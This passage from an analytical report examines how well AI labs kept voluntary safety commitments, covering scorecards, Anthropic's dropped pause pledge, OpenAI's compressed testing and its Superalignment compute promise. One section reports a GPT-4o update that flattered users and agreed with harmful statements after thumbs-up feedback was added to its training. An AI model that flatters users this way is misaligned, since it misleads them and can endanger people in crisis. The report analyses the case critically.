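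The record isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, since each would lead nearly everyone to sign. It is also unclear whether the board was trying to slow anything down. An independent review found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from safety concerns. Toner has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, which would make trust and safety hard to separate. But the dispute was over whether the directors could rely on their chief executive, not over a particular model or release.

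The 2023 crisis at OpenAI shows that a board's legal power is little use if the staff and the main supplier can go elsewhere together. The 2025 restructuring gave OpenAI's Foundation clearer legal rights but did not fix this weakness. Anthropic's trust could face the same problem, although the company has far more cash than OpenAI had in 2023. Its employees' shares also now have a public market, so less depends on a single private sale.

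### The documents in Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI provides some of the most direct evidence about motives. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started xAI, sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and others had abandoned the charitable mission for profit. OpenAI answered that Musk had himself wanted a for-profit company under his control and was now trying to hold back a competitor. As of November 2026, the suit had not undone OpenAI's restructuring. The Foundation still controlled the company, which was preparing to list its shares.

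The documents support parts of both stories. In private notes from 2017, Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He also wrote that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit away from Musk. OpenAI says Musk's lawyers quoted the notes out of context. In an email the same year, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk they feared his proposed terms could give him absolute control over a very powerful AI. They also asked Altman in that email whether building such an AI was really his main motivation. In 2018 Musk wrote to his former colleagues that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year immediately or should forget about competing with Google.

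OpenAI's founders were thinking about wealth, power, rivalry and danger before they had a product to sell. The notes and emails concern who would own the organisation and how it would raise money. Neither they nor the labs' accounts and charters show a founder skipping a test or moving up a release date for profit. To connect money to a particular safety decision, an outsider would need records of what the testers recommended, how much the managers expected a delay to cost, and who overruled whom.

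## How well companies kept their voluntary commitments

Outsiders rarely see a lab's internal records, but they can compare what it promised in public with what it has since published. Several groups have scored labs this way. A high score may mean that a lab kept its word, but it can also mean that it wrote a detailed promise or published a lot.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025).

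The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For example, the promise to encourage outsiders to report flaws became two indicators, whether a company offered bounties or prizes and whether its existing bug bounty programme covered AI systems. A company scored 1 if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

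The average score was 53%, but the four frontier labs in the study averaged 77% (see table). OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, scored lowest, at 13%.

| Commitment | All 16 companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 100% |
| Publish reports on models | 64% | 82% |
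| Research risks to society | 55% | 75% |
| Share information about risks | 53% | 88% |
| Test models by attacking them (red-teaming) | 35% | 83% |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges | 35% | 50% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 75% |
| Protect model weights | 17% | 42% |

Weights are the learned values that make up a model, and anyone who steals them can run a copy. The 17% average for protecting them depends on the score for Palantir, a data-analysis firm. Wang and colleagues give Palantir 0% on this commitment in their text but 100% in their detailed tables. The higher score would raise the average to 23%, still the lowest of any commitment.

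### What a zero means

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found too little public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, which doesn't show that the company broke it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company could guard its weights well and have good reason not to say how, because describing the defences might help a thief. Meta scored 0% on weight security, but at the time it was giving away the weights of its flagship model.

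A missing report may not be a breach, because a company had nothing to report unless it released a model its promises covered. The companies that signed in July 2023 made promises only about models more powerful than any then on the market, and those that signed in September made promises only about models more powerful than their own best one.

Other scoring choices favoured the companies. Half of them made no audio or image models but still received all four points for marking AI-generated content. Leaving those points out lowers the overall average from 53% to 50%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even if a company's other conduct worked against them. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

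A high score also doesn't show that the promise changed the company's behavior. OpenAI had outside experts attack GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House to do this kind of testing. To estimate the effect of the commitments, researchers would need scores from before July 2023, or from similar companies that never signed, and the study has neither. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, although both had more than 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earlier group's ordinary business practices were already closer to the commitments.

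The authors were at Brown, Harvard and Stanford. A Stanford fellowship funded one of them, Rishi Bommasani. He also had a role in the European Union's codes of practice for AI, which the paper describes as entirely unrelated.

### The Seoul commitments

The signatories of the 2024 Seoul commitments promised to publish safety frameworks, and it is easy to check whether they have. SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, counted twelve that had published one and six, including Inflection AI and Mistral, that had not. Its count leaves out IBM and Samsung, which also signed.

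More recently, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tracked nine companies up to 3 June 2026, seven of which had signed. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had published frameworks, while Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) still hadn't, two years after promising to. The index lists Anthropic and Meta as having substantially put their frameworks into practice, and Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI as still doing so. Anthropic's entry is based on the company's own answer to a survey, and the institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it.

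The number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report (2025). The Seoul promise probably contributed, but new laws in California and the European Union may have too, since they were about to require similar documents from some developers.

SaferAI evaluated the content of the twelve published frameworks in a study first released in December 2025 and later revised. It scored them on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, decides how much risk is acceptable, reduces risk, and oversees the whole process. Each of these four areas counts for a quarter of the score.

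SaferAI rated twelve companies, and Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. SaferAI chose a demanding standard and acknowledges that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so much of the shortfall comes from missing practices that at least one competitor has already written down.

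The commonest gaps concern the parts of a framework that would let an outsider tell whether a company had kept it:

- No company states how likely a given amount of harm would have to be before it became unacceptable.
- No company sets a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as the share of attempts to get around them that may succeed.
- No company promises to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.
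- No company has a proper process for discovering kinds of risk that it isn't already looking for.
- Eight of the twelve scored 25% or less on having a clear policy to halt development if safeguards prove inadequate, and none scored above 50%.

By contrast, ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model. The typical framework therefore gives more detail about how the company makes this decision than about what evidence would lead it not to proceed.

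Some companies may have scored low because their frameworks have a different purpose. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the frameworks of Cohere and NVIDIA emphasise risks in particular fields rather than focusing only on catastrophes.

SaferAI judged only the text of the frameworks, so a company with good unpublished practices would score too low, and one that ignored a detailed framework would score too high. For instance, xAI had committed to sharing its test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. SaferAI also helped G42, an Abu Dhabi company, write the framework that came third, with 24%. The scores predate the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy. SaferAI last updated its public ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life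 Institute.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, from public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, using US university letter grades. They decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The overall grade is the average across the six areas.

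| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

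The industry as a whole was weakest in "existential safety," which covers a company's preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the index lists its grade as a C in one place and a C+ in another. The institute also added two indicators, one on serious incidents and one on military use, and a new reviewer joined the panel.

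xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh is harder to dismiss. Reviewers criticised reports that people had used its Grok model to create sexual images of others, including minors. But xAI also failed to return the survey for the first time since the first edition, so some of its decline may reflect silence. In the previous round, five of eight companies had answered, as Fortune (2025) reported.

The index grades the quality of a company's safety work more than whether it kept particular promises, but two of its findings bear on this directly. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger levels. Outside testing, which companies promised the White House in 2023, may also come late. OpenAI told the institute that external testing of its model finished only after a period of broad use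 inside the company. Testing on that schedule would satisfy a promise to test before release, but would leave much of the risk from internal use unexamined.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes the index as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything durable. The weakened pledges are better evidence of this than the grades, since the three leading companies' grades have hardly changed.

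The institute has a stake in the debate. It organised an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed that statement, so a company can lose credit for disagreeing with the organisation that grades it. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Two of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur and David Krueger, founded advocacy groups of their own, although the institute says it chose panel members without conflicts of interest. Much of the institute's money comes from a gift of cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, made in 2021. Elon Musk, whose company xAI received an F, was an early donor.

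These interests probably don't explain the order at the top, since Anthropic and OpenAI also take the first two places in SaferAI's evaluation and in the White House study. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three scorecards reward companies for publishing, and the index uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its grades on safety frameworks. Further down, the order depends on what each scorecard measures. SaferAI puts Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments, while the index, which also counts research and testing, puts Google DeepMind well ahead.

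### Do companies keep the promises that pay?

Critics of self-regulation often say that companies keep the promises that also serve their business and neglect those that only cost money. The White House study offers the best chance to test this claim because it scores many different promises the same way.

Whether the scores support the claim that companies better keep promises that serve their business depends on which promises one puts in that group. Red-teaming finds faults before customers do, weight security protects a lab's most valuable property, bounties buy cheap help from outside experts, and public reports show customers what a model can do. These four commitments average 38%, while the other four, which mainly benefit other people, average 59%. This contradicts the claim. But someone could argue that marking AI images protects a company's reputation and that red-teaming is mostly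 a cost. Swapping those two changes the averages to 52% for promises that serve the business and 45% for the rest, which supports the claim. With only eight commitments, anyone who sorts them after seeing the scores can get either answer.

Weight security fits the claim especially poorly, because few promises serve a lab's interests better, yet this one has the lowest score. The most likely explanation is that companies do more to protect their weights than they disclose. If so, the score is weak evidence of how they behave.

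Comparing indicators within one commitment avoids some of these problems. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, but only five published safety evaluations. The claim predicts this gap, and secrecy is less of an excuse for it because both promises called for publication. However, the five were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so there was no gap among the four frontier labs. Most of the other companies weren't building frontier models and may have had less to evaluate.

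A similar comparison for red-teaming does not support the claim. Eight companies showed evidence of external red-teaming and seven of internal red-teaming. The claim predicts that fewer companies would allow external red-teaming, because letting outsiders attack a model is more likely to embarrass a company than having its own staff do it.

The scores therefore fit the claim in places but don't support it overall. They fit another explanation about as well, that companies neglect promises that are vague or can't be checked. The eight companies that make audio or image models averaged 84% on the commitment to label such content, where an industry standard spells out what to do, and six of them sit on that standard's steering committee. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, which would cost little and might be good publicity, but the promise never specified what would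 count. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated voluntary commitments as failing on accountability because no outside body could demand an explanation from a lab or penalise it. This is one analyst's rating, and Rost notes that others might judge borderline cases differently.

The weakened pause pledges are better evidence for the claim than anything in the White House scores. A pause is probably the largest sacrifice a lab can promise, and it offers the least commercial return if rivals keep going. The labs rewrote these promises themselves, so vague wording doesn't explain the change, and some of the new versions make a pause depend on what competitors do. This matches the race models' prediction that a lab will hold back only if it expects its rivals to do the same.

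## Cases in which labs weakened commitments or hurried releases

A scorecard can show that a lab changed or neglected a promise, but seldom why. The reasons are clearer in individual decisions where the old and new wording are both public and the company has explained the change. The best-documented example is Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

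Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher levels for more dangerous models. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outran its ability to make them safe. The company called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government's AI summit that autumn, and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

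By 2025 the promise had become more specific. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required ASL-3 security for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons. ASL-3 security protects a model's weights against theft by most criminals and other non-state groups. If that security wasn't ready, Anthropic could use interim measures that were just as strong or, failing that, would delete the model's weights. It would also stop training any model at least as capable as the one it couldn't yet protect.

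Anthropic removed the promise to pause in version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026. The table compares version 2.2 with version 3.4, which the company still listed as current in December 2026.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If required safeguards are missing | "We will pause training" until ASL-3 security is in place | "We would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" |
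| Role of competitors | Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival reached the same danger level without similar safeguards | Anthropic promises to delay only if it has a clear lead or its rivals are also careful |
| Protection against theft by governments, once AI greatly speeds up AI research | Required | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Who approves going ahead | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy | The same two people, plus the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the case depends heavily on risks from rivals' models |

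The two remaining promises to delay in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or would be part of an AI-driven doubling in the pace of progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

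If a careless rival is three months behind, Anthropic has no clear lead and not all of its competitors are careful, so neither promise applies. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that a leader in this situation will cut safety. The promise to match careful rivals is more useful, because it resembles the conditional restraint that Fudenberg and Koh found could hold between two firms.

Anthropic was open about the role of competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In its policy document, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful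 one would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the promise in anticipation of such a conflict, before any rival had forced the choice.

This is strong evidence that rivalry mattered. The evidence that money mattered is weaker, because the reason Anthropic gave was its influence on safety, not its sales. But a lab that falls behind loses both influence and sales, so outsiders can't tell from the decision which loss worried Anthropic more.

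### Is the new policy more honest?

The old promise was less firm than it sounded, because it had an escape clause. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, note that the 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened this to cover any rival that was about to reach one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The clause was in a footnote, and many people continued to believe that the promise was binding. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them.

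They were unhappy about the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They had already thought an actual pause unlikely, and they prefer an open admission to a promise that the company would break or explain away. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments, but he too thinks it is better to break them officially now than silently later.

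The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to underestimate its models. If staff decided that a model had crossed a threshold, the company might have to stop work for months or years. Because the evidence was often unclear, that pressure could affect the decision. Anthropic (2026) says its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either, and slower laboratory trials finish only after more powerful models have come out. Two weeks before rewriting the policy, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that this ability was becoming hard to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

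Some of the old requirements may also have been impossible for one company to meet. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes the highest level of security against the most capable governments as "currently not possible". A promise to pause until Anthropic reached that level could have meant pausing indefinitely.

In place of the old promise, Anthropic now publishes two kinds of document. In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, the company must assess the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, it sets public goals for safety work. It met two of these goals within about five weeks, but both were modest. It launched some security research projects and wrote an internal report on data retention.

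Outsiders learn more from a Risk Report than they did from the old policy, but the report puts less pressure on the company. Because a pause would have been costly, it would have been a convincing sign that Anthropic thought the danger was serious. Williams and Freund doubt that a report admitting high risk while defending a release would have the same effect. Anthropic also sets its own goals and judges its own progress. It must get an outside review only if a highly capable model is involved and the public report leaves out important information, though since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to ask for a review at any time.

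Williams and Freund also objected that a company which blames a collective problem should be pushing harder for regulation. Amodei's calls for a law later that year partly answer this. Anthropic also kept its freedom to stop, and delayed a training run in November, as Ortutay reported. Still, the main defence of the new policy shares much of the case against self-regulation, since it depends on the assumption that a lab under competitive pressure should not, or would not, keep a burdensome promise if its competitors do not.

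### Clauses that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had put similar conditions in their own safety frameworks before Anthropic's rewrite. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It set four conditions. OpenAI would have to:

- confirm that the rival's system had really changed the risk
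- announce the adjustment publicly
- judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is less specific. The company recommends some precautions for the whole industry, and says its own adoption of them "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It argues that some safeguards do society little good unless every relevant developer uses them.

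This reasoning works better for misuse than for accidents. If anyone can already get instructions for a weapon from one company's model, a second company prevents little harm by making its own model refuse. But a system that might escape its lab's control adds another chance of disaster, even if a rival already has a dangerous system.

The clauses could also let lower standards spread. If safeguards were scored out of 100, with OpenAI at 80 and a careless rival at 40, OpenAI could drop to 41 as long as it met its other conditions. A third company could then cite both to justify lowering its own safeguards. OpenAI's promise to stay above the rival at least sets a floor, which Google DeepMind's wording lacks. The companies argue that a lab with no such clause would abandon its framework once a rival got ahead, and would do so without the announcement that OpenAI has promised.

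*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published by OpenAI in August 2026, disclosed early evidence that the company's coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company was rewriting the framework and had added monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%. The rewrite alone is not evidence of weaker standards, because a lab that only wanted to spend less on safety would be unlikely to accept that overhead.

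### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to this problem over that period.

The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other groups. That month Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the work, reported that managers had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that its share had never come close to 20%. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

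Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. That summer, after a group of US senators asked whether the company would honour the promise, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the 20% had always been for safety work across the whole company, not for one team. The original announcement partly supports this, because OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But it had promised the computing power for work on controlling superintelligent systems, whereas safety work across the company could include filtering abusive messages in ChatGPT.

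It was also unclear how much computing power OpenAI had promised. Suppose the company had secured 100 units by July 2023 and had 1,000 units three years later. A fifth of the first figure is 20 units, or 2% of the later total. Kwon's version, 20% of the company's computing resources, could mean as much as 200 units. OpenAI has not published figures that would let an outsider check either reading.

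OpenAI could not strictly have broken a four-year promise after ten months, because it could have provided most of the computing power later. Dissolving the team made it harder to believe that it would. The refusals suggest that the team lost out to other uses of scarce chips, and Leike's remark about products suggests those uses were commercial. But some of the chips may have gone to other research, and outsiders cannot tell how much the team lost to products without seeing the internal requests.

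### Less time for testing

OpenAI spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. Its next flagship, GPT-4o, came out on 13 May 2024, and the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week. Some employees told the newspaper that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release.

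The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference, which began the day after the launch, and that safety staff had nine days for testing and worked very long hours. If so, this is the clearest known case of a rival's schedule limiting the time for safety tests. The Journal's sources also said that a later analysis found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standard allowed. In a report that August, OpenAI rated the model's persuasive ability a "medium" risk, which its rules allowed for release. The company told the Post that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

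In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, that staff and outside groups had days for assessments that had once taken months. They said some testers had less than a week to check o3, a model designed for long chains of reasoning, and blamed competitive pressure. A person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the tests.

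OpenAI answered that automated tests had made its work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. Automation could explain part of the change, since a program can run tests in an afternoon that once took a team a week. Testers who know an earlier model also have a better idea of where to look. Automation helps less with unfamiliar dangers, because someone has to think of a danger before anyone can automate a test for it.

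None of this clearly broke a promise. The White House commitments called for testing before release but did not say how long it should last, so a lab could cut its testing from six months to six days without violating them.

Google also released Gemini 2.5 Pro before documenting it. The model became available on 25 March 2025, but Google did not publish a model card until mid-April, by which time anyone could use the model for free. Google had promised the White House that it would publish reports on all significant new models. A Google executive told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that the company had already tested the model for safety. The executive also linked Google's faster releases to the need to keep up with the industry. A late report is less serious than a missed test, but the delay meant that outsiders could not judge the tests while people were already using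 the model.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon found that it praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything, including statements that suggested a mental health crisis. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It had already ruled out such flattery in its Model Spec, a public guide to how its models should behave.

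OpenAI published two accounts of what had gone wrong. The company trains its models on ratings of their answers from several sources, called reward signals, and for this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that the new signal and other changes had together weakened its main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

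Before OpenAI launched the update, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company's automated tests looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release specifically measured flattery. It trusted the users' response and launched the update, a decision it later said was wrong. It then promised to treat problems of behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when it couldn't measure them precisely.

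OpenAI's account does not show a financial motive, because a thumbs-up button measures satisfaction rather than revenue. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that the version had also done well because users were more likely to return to it daily, which is much closer to a commercial goal. OpenAI said after the withdrawal that it does not judge ChatGPT by how much time people spend on it. Speed may also have mattered, as an OpenAI employee wrote on X days before the withdrawal that this was the company's quickest update yet to its main GPT-4o line.

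The case also shows competition correcting a fault. Millions of people could see the flattery, many complained, and OpenAI reversed the update within days. As Trout argued about frequent failures in general, a company has good commercial reasons to fix a problem its customers notice. If the flattery had been a little less obvious, the model might have kept its good ratings and stayed in ChatGPT.

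### How much the cases can prove

These cases can't show how often labs hurry, because reporters hear about rushed tests from unhappy employees, and there is usually no story when a manager gives testers an extra month and nothing goes wrong. Most of the examples come from OpenAI, which has the best-known product and has lost many safety researchers who were willing to talk. Yet OpenAI still scored near the top of the scorecards. A lab that attracts fewer reporters or publishes fewer promises could behave worse and appear less often.

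In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI denied this and said the team still existed. A reorganisation can weaken a team's work or leave it much as it was, and outsiders who see only the change in structure can't tell which has happened.

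A company may also change a promise because it has learned something. In its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late, then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. Anthropic said the shorter interval had led to rushed, lower-quality tests. That reason is believable, although the new rule was also easier to keep.

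Another change is harder to judge. On 14 May 2025, eight days before first putting its ASL-3 safeguards into effect, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that people seeking weapons were more likely to trick the model into helping them than to steal it, and that few employees would be able to steal it. The argument may well be correct, but Anthropic made it just as the stricter rule was about to apply, and a company that only wanted to avoid the expense could have given the same explanation.

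## Cases in which labs held back at a cost

A lab that slows down may have several reasons for doing so, just as a lab that loosens a rule may. To show that labs can restrain themselves against their own financial interest, an act of restraint should pass four tests:

- It costs the company something, such as sales, staff time or part of its lead.
- The company chose it, and no regulator, accident or shortage forced it.
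- Outsiders can check that it happened.
- It lasts even if rivals do not follow.

In the case that comes closest to passing all four, Anthropic risked a contract worth up to $200 million in February 2026 by refusing to let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government told its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its sales to military contractors. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours, and Anthropic still did not give way. Claude then rose to the top of Apple's American app chart, but Anthropic could hardly have expected that. The episode is strong evidence against the claim that labs always put profit first. It is weaker evidence that a lab would give up its technical lead, because the dispute was over how a customer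 could use a model rather than how fast a lab built one, and a technical lead is worth far more than one contract.

### Anthropic's measures of 30 November 2026

In its best-known step that day, Anthropic postponed the pretraining (the long first stage of training) of its next model from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, which delayed some launches, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. These classifiers are separate programs that scan requests and answers for signs of misuse, such as a planned cyberattack. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research meant to improve later ones.

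In the preceding months, Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train its models and run them for customers. More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were now following, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on its next AI model to improve safety*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) adds that the company delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

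Moving engineers to security work may set a lab back more than the other steps. Those engineers are no longer designing the next model, whereas chips left free by one training run can be used for other work the same day.

Amodei says that no security incident prompted the delay, so it seems to have been Anthropic's own choice, though the company was under pressure to act. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, Nolan reports, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. In September David Sacks had dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their call for pacing would look like another bid for regulatory capture (quoted in Berkowitz (2026), *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

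### Is the training delay real, and does it matter?

The delay's greatest weakness is that outsiders can't easily verify it. Readers of StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) raised this problem within hours. One suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a group of models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. Labs do alternate between these stages, so a gap in pretraining doesn't prove restraint. Another reader was suspicious because the delay would end around the time the new Congress took office.

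Others replied that faking a pause would be a foolish risk. Many employees would know, one of them might well tell the press, and Anthropic would then lose the trust it had built up, for very little gain. Investors could probably also sue if the announcement were false. Roger Dearnaley, another reader, pointed to the staff transfers, which a natural gap in the training cycle would not explain. These replies make a completely fake pause unlikely. They don't rule out that part of the delay would have happened anyway. Outsiders can't yet tell, but an evaluator with access to the company's plans from October and its records of chip use could find out.

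People also disagree about how much the delay sets Anthropic back. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, six weeks would be nearly half of its lead. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay sets back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Research continues during the delay, so a run that starts in January can use better methods than one that started in November.

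If Lifland is right, the delay gives the public little extra time and barely reduces Anthropic's technical lead. It is therefore hard for either Anthropic or its critics to claim that the pause is both trivial and a great sacrifice. The commercial cost could still be larger, since a product released six weeks late loses six weeks of sales even if the research is hardly behind. The delay may also have a security benefit that Lifland's figure leaves out, because a thief needs only one opportunity to steal a model's weights, and Anthropic is using the weeks to make theft harder.

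The 14-day wait may matter more if Anthropic keeps to it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that even if six more generations of models remain before people lose control, the waits would add only 84 days. He is scathing about this, but even 84 days overstates the delay, because it assumes that no progress happens during a wait, when the lab in fact keeps working with its previous model. Suppose a new model would make research 20% faster. In 14 days, the lab would do with the old model what it could have done with the new one in about 11.7. Each wait would therefore delay the lab by about 2.3 days, and six would delay it by about two weeks.

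Lifland's more detailed estimate is similar. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait while AI took over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All these figures have wide margins of error.

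The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days gives a rough idea of how far Anthropic will go alone. The Straits Times attributes the gap to investors' pressure to keep up in the race. Anthropic had already explained in June why it would not stop by itself. According to Quartz, it argued that a pause by one lab would change who leads the field without bringing about the wider deliberation needed, and that a credible slowdown would require several leading labs in several countries to stop together and verify that the others had stopped.

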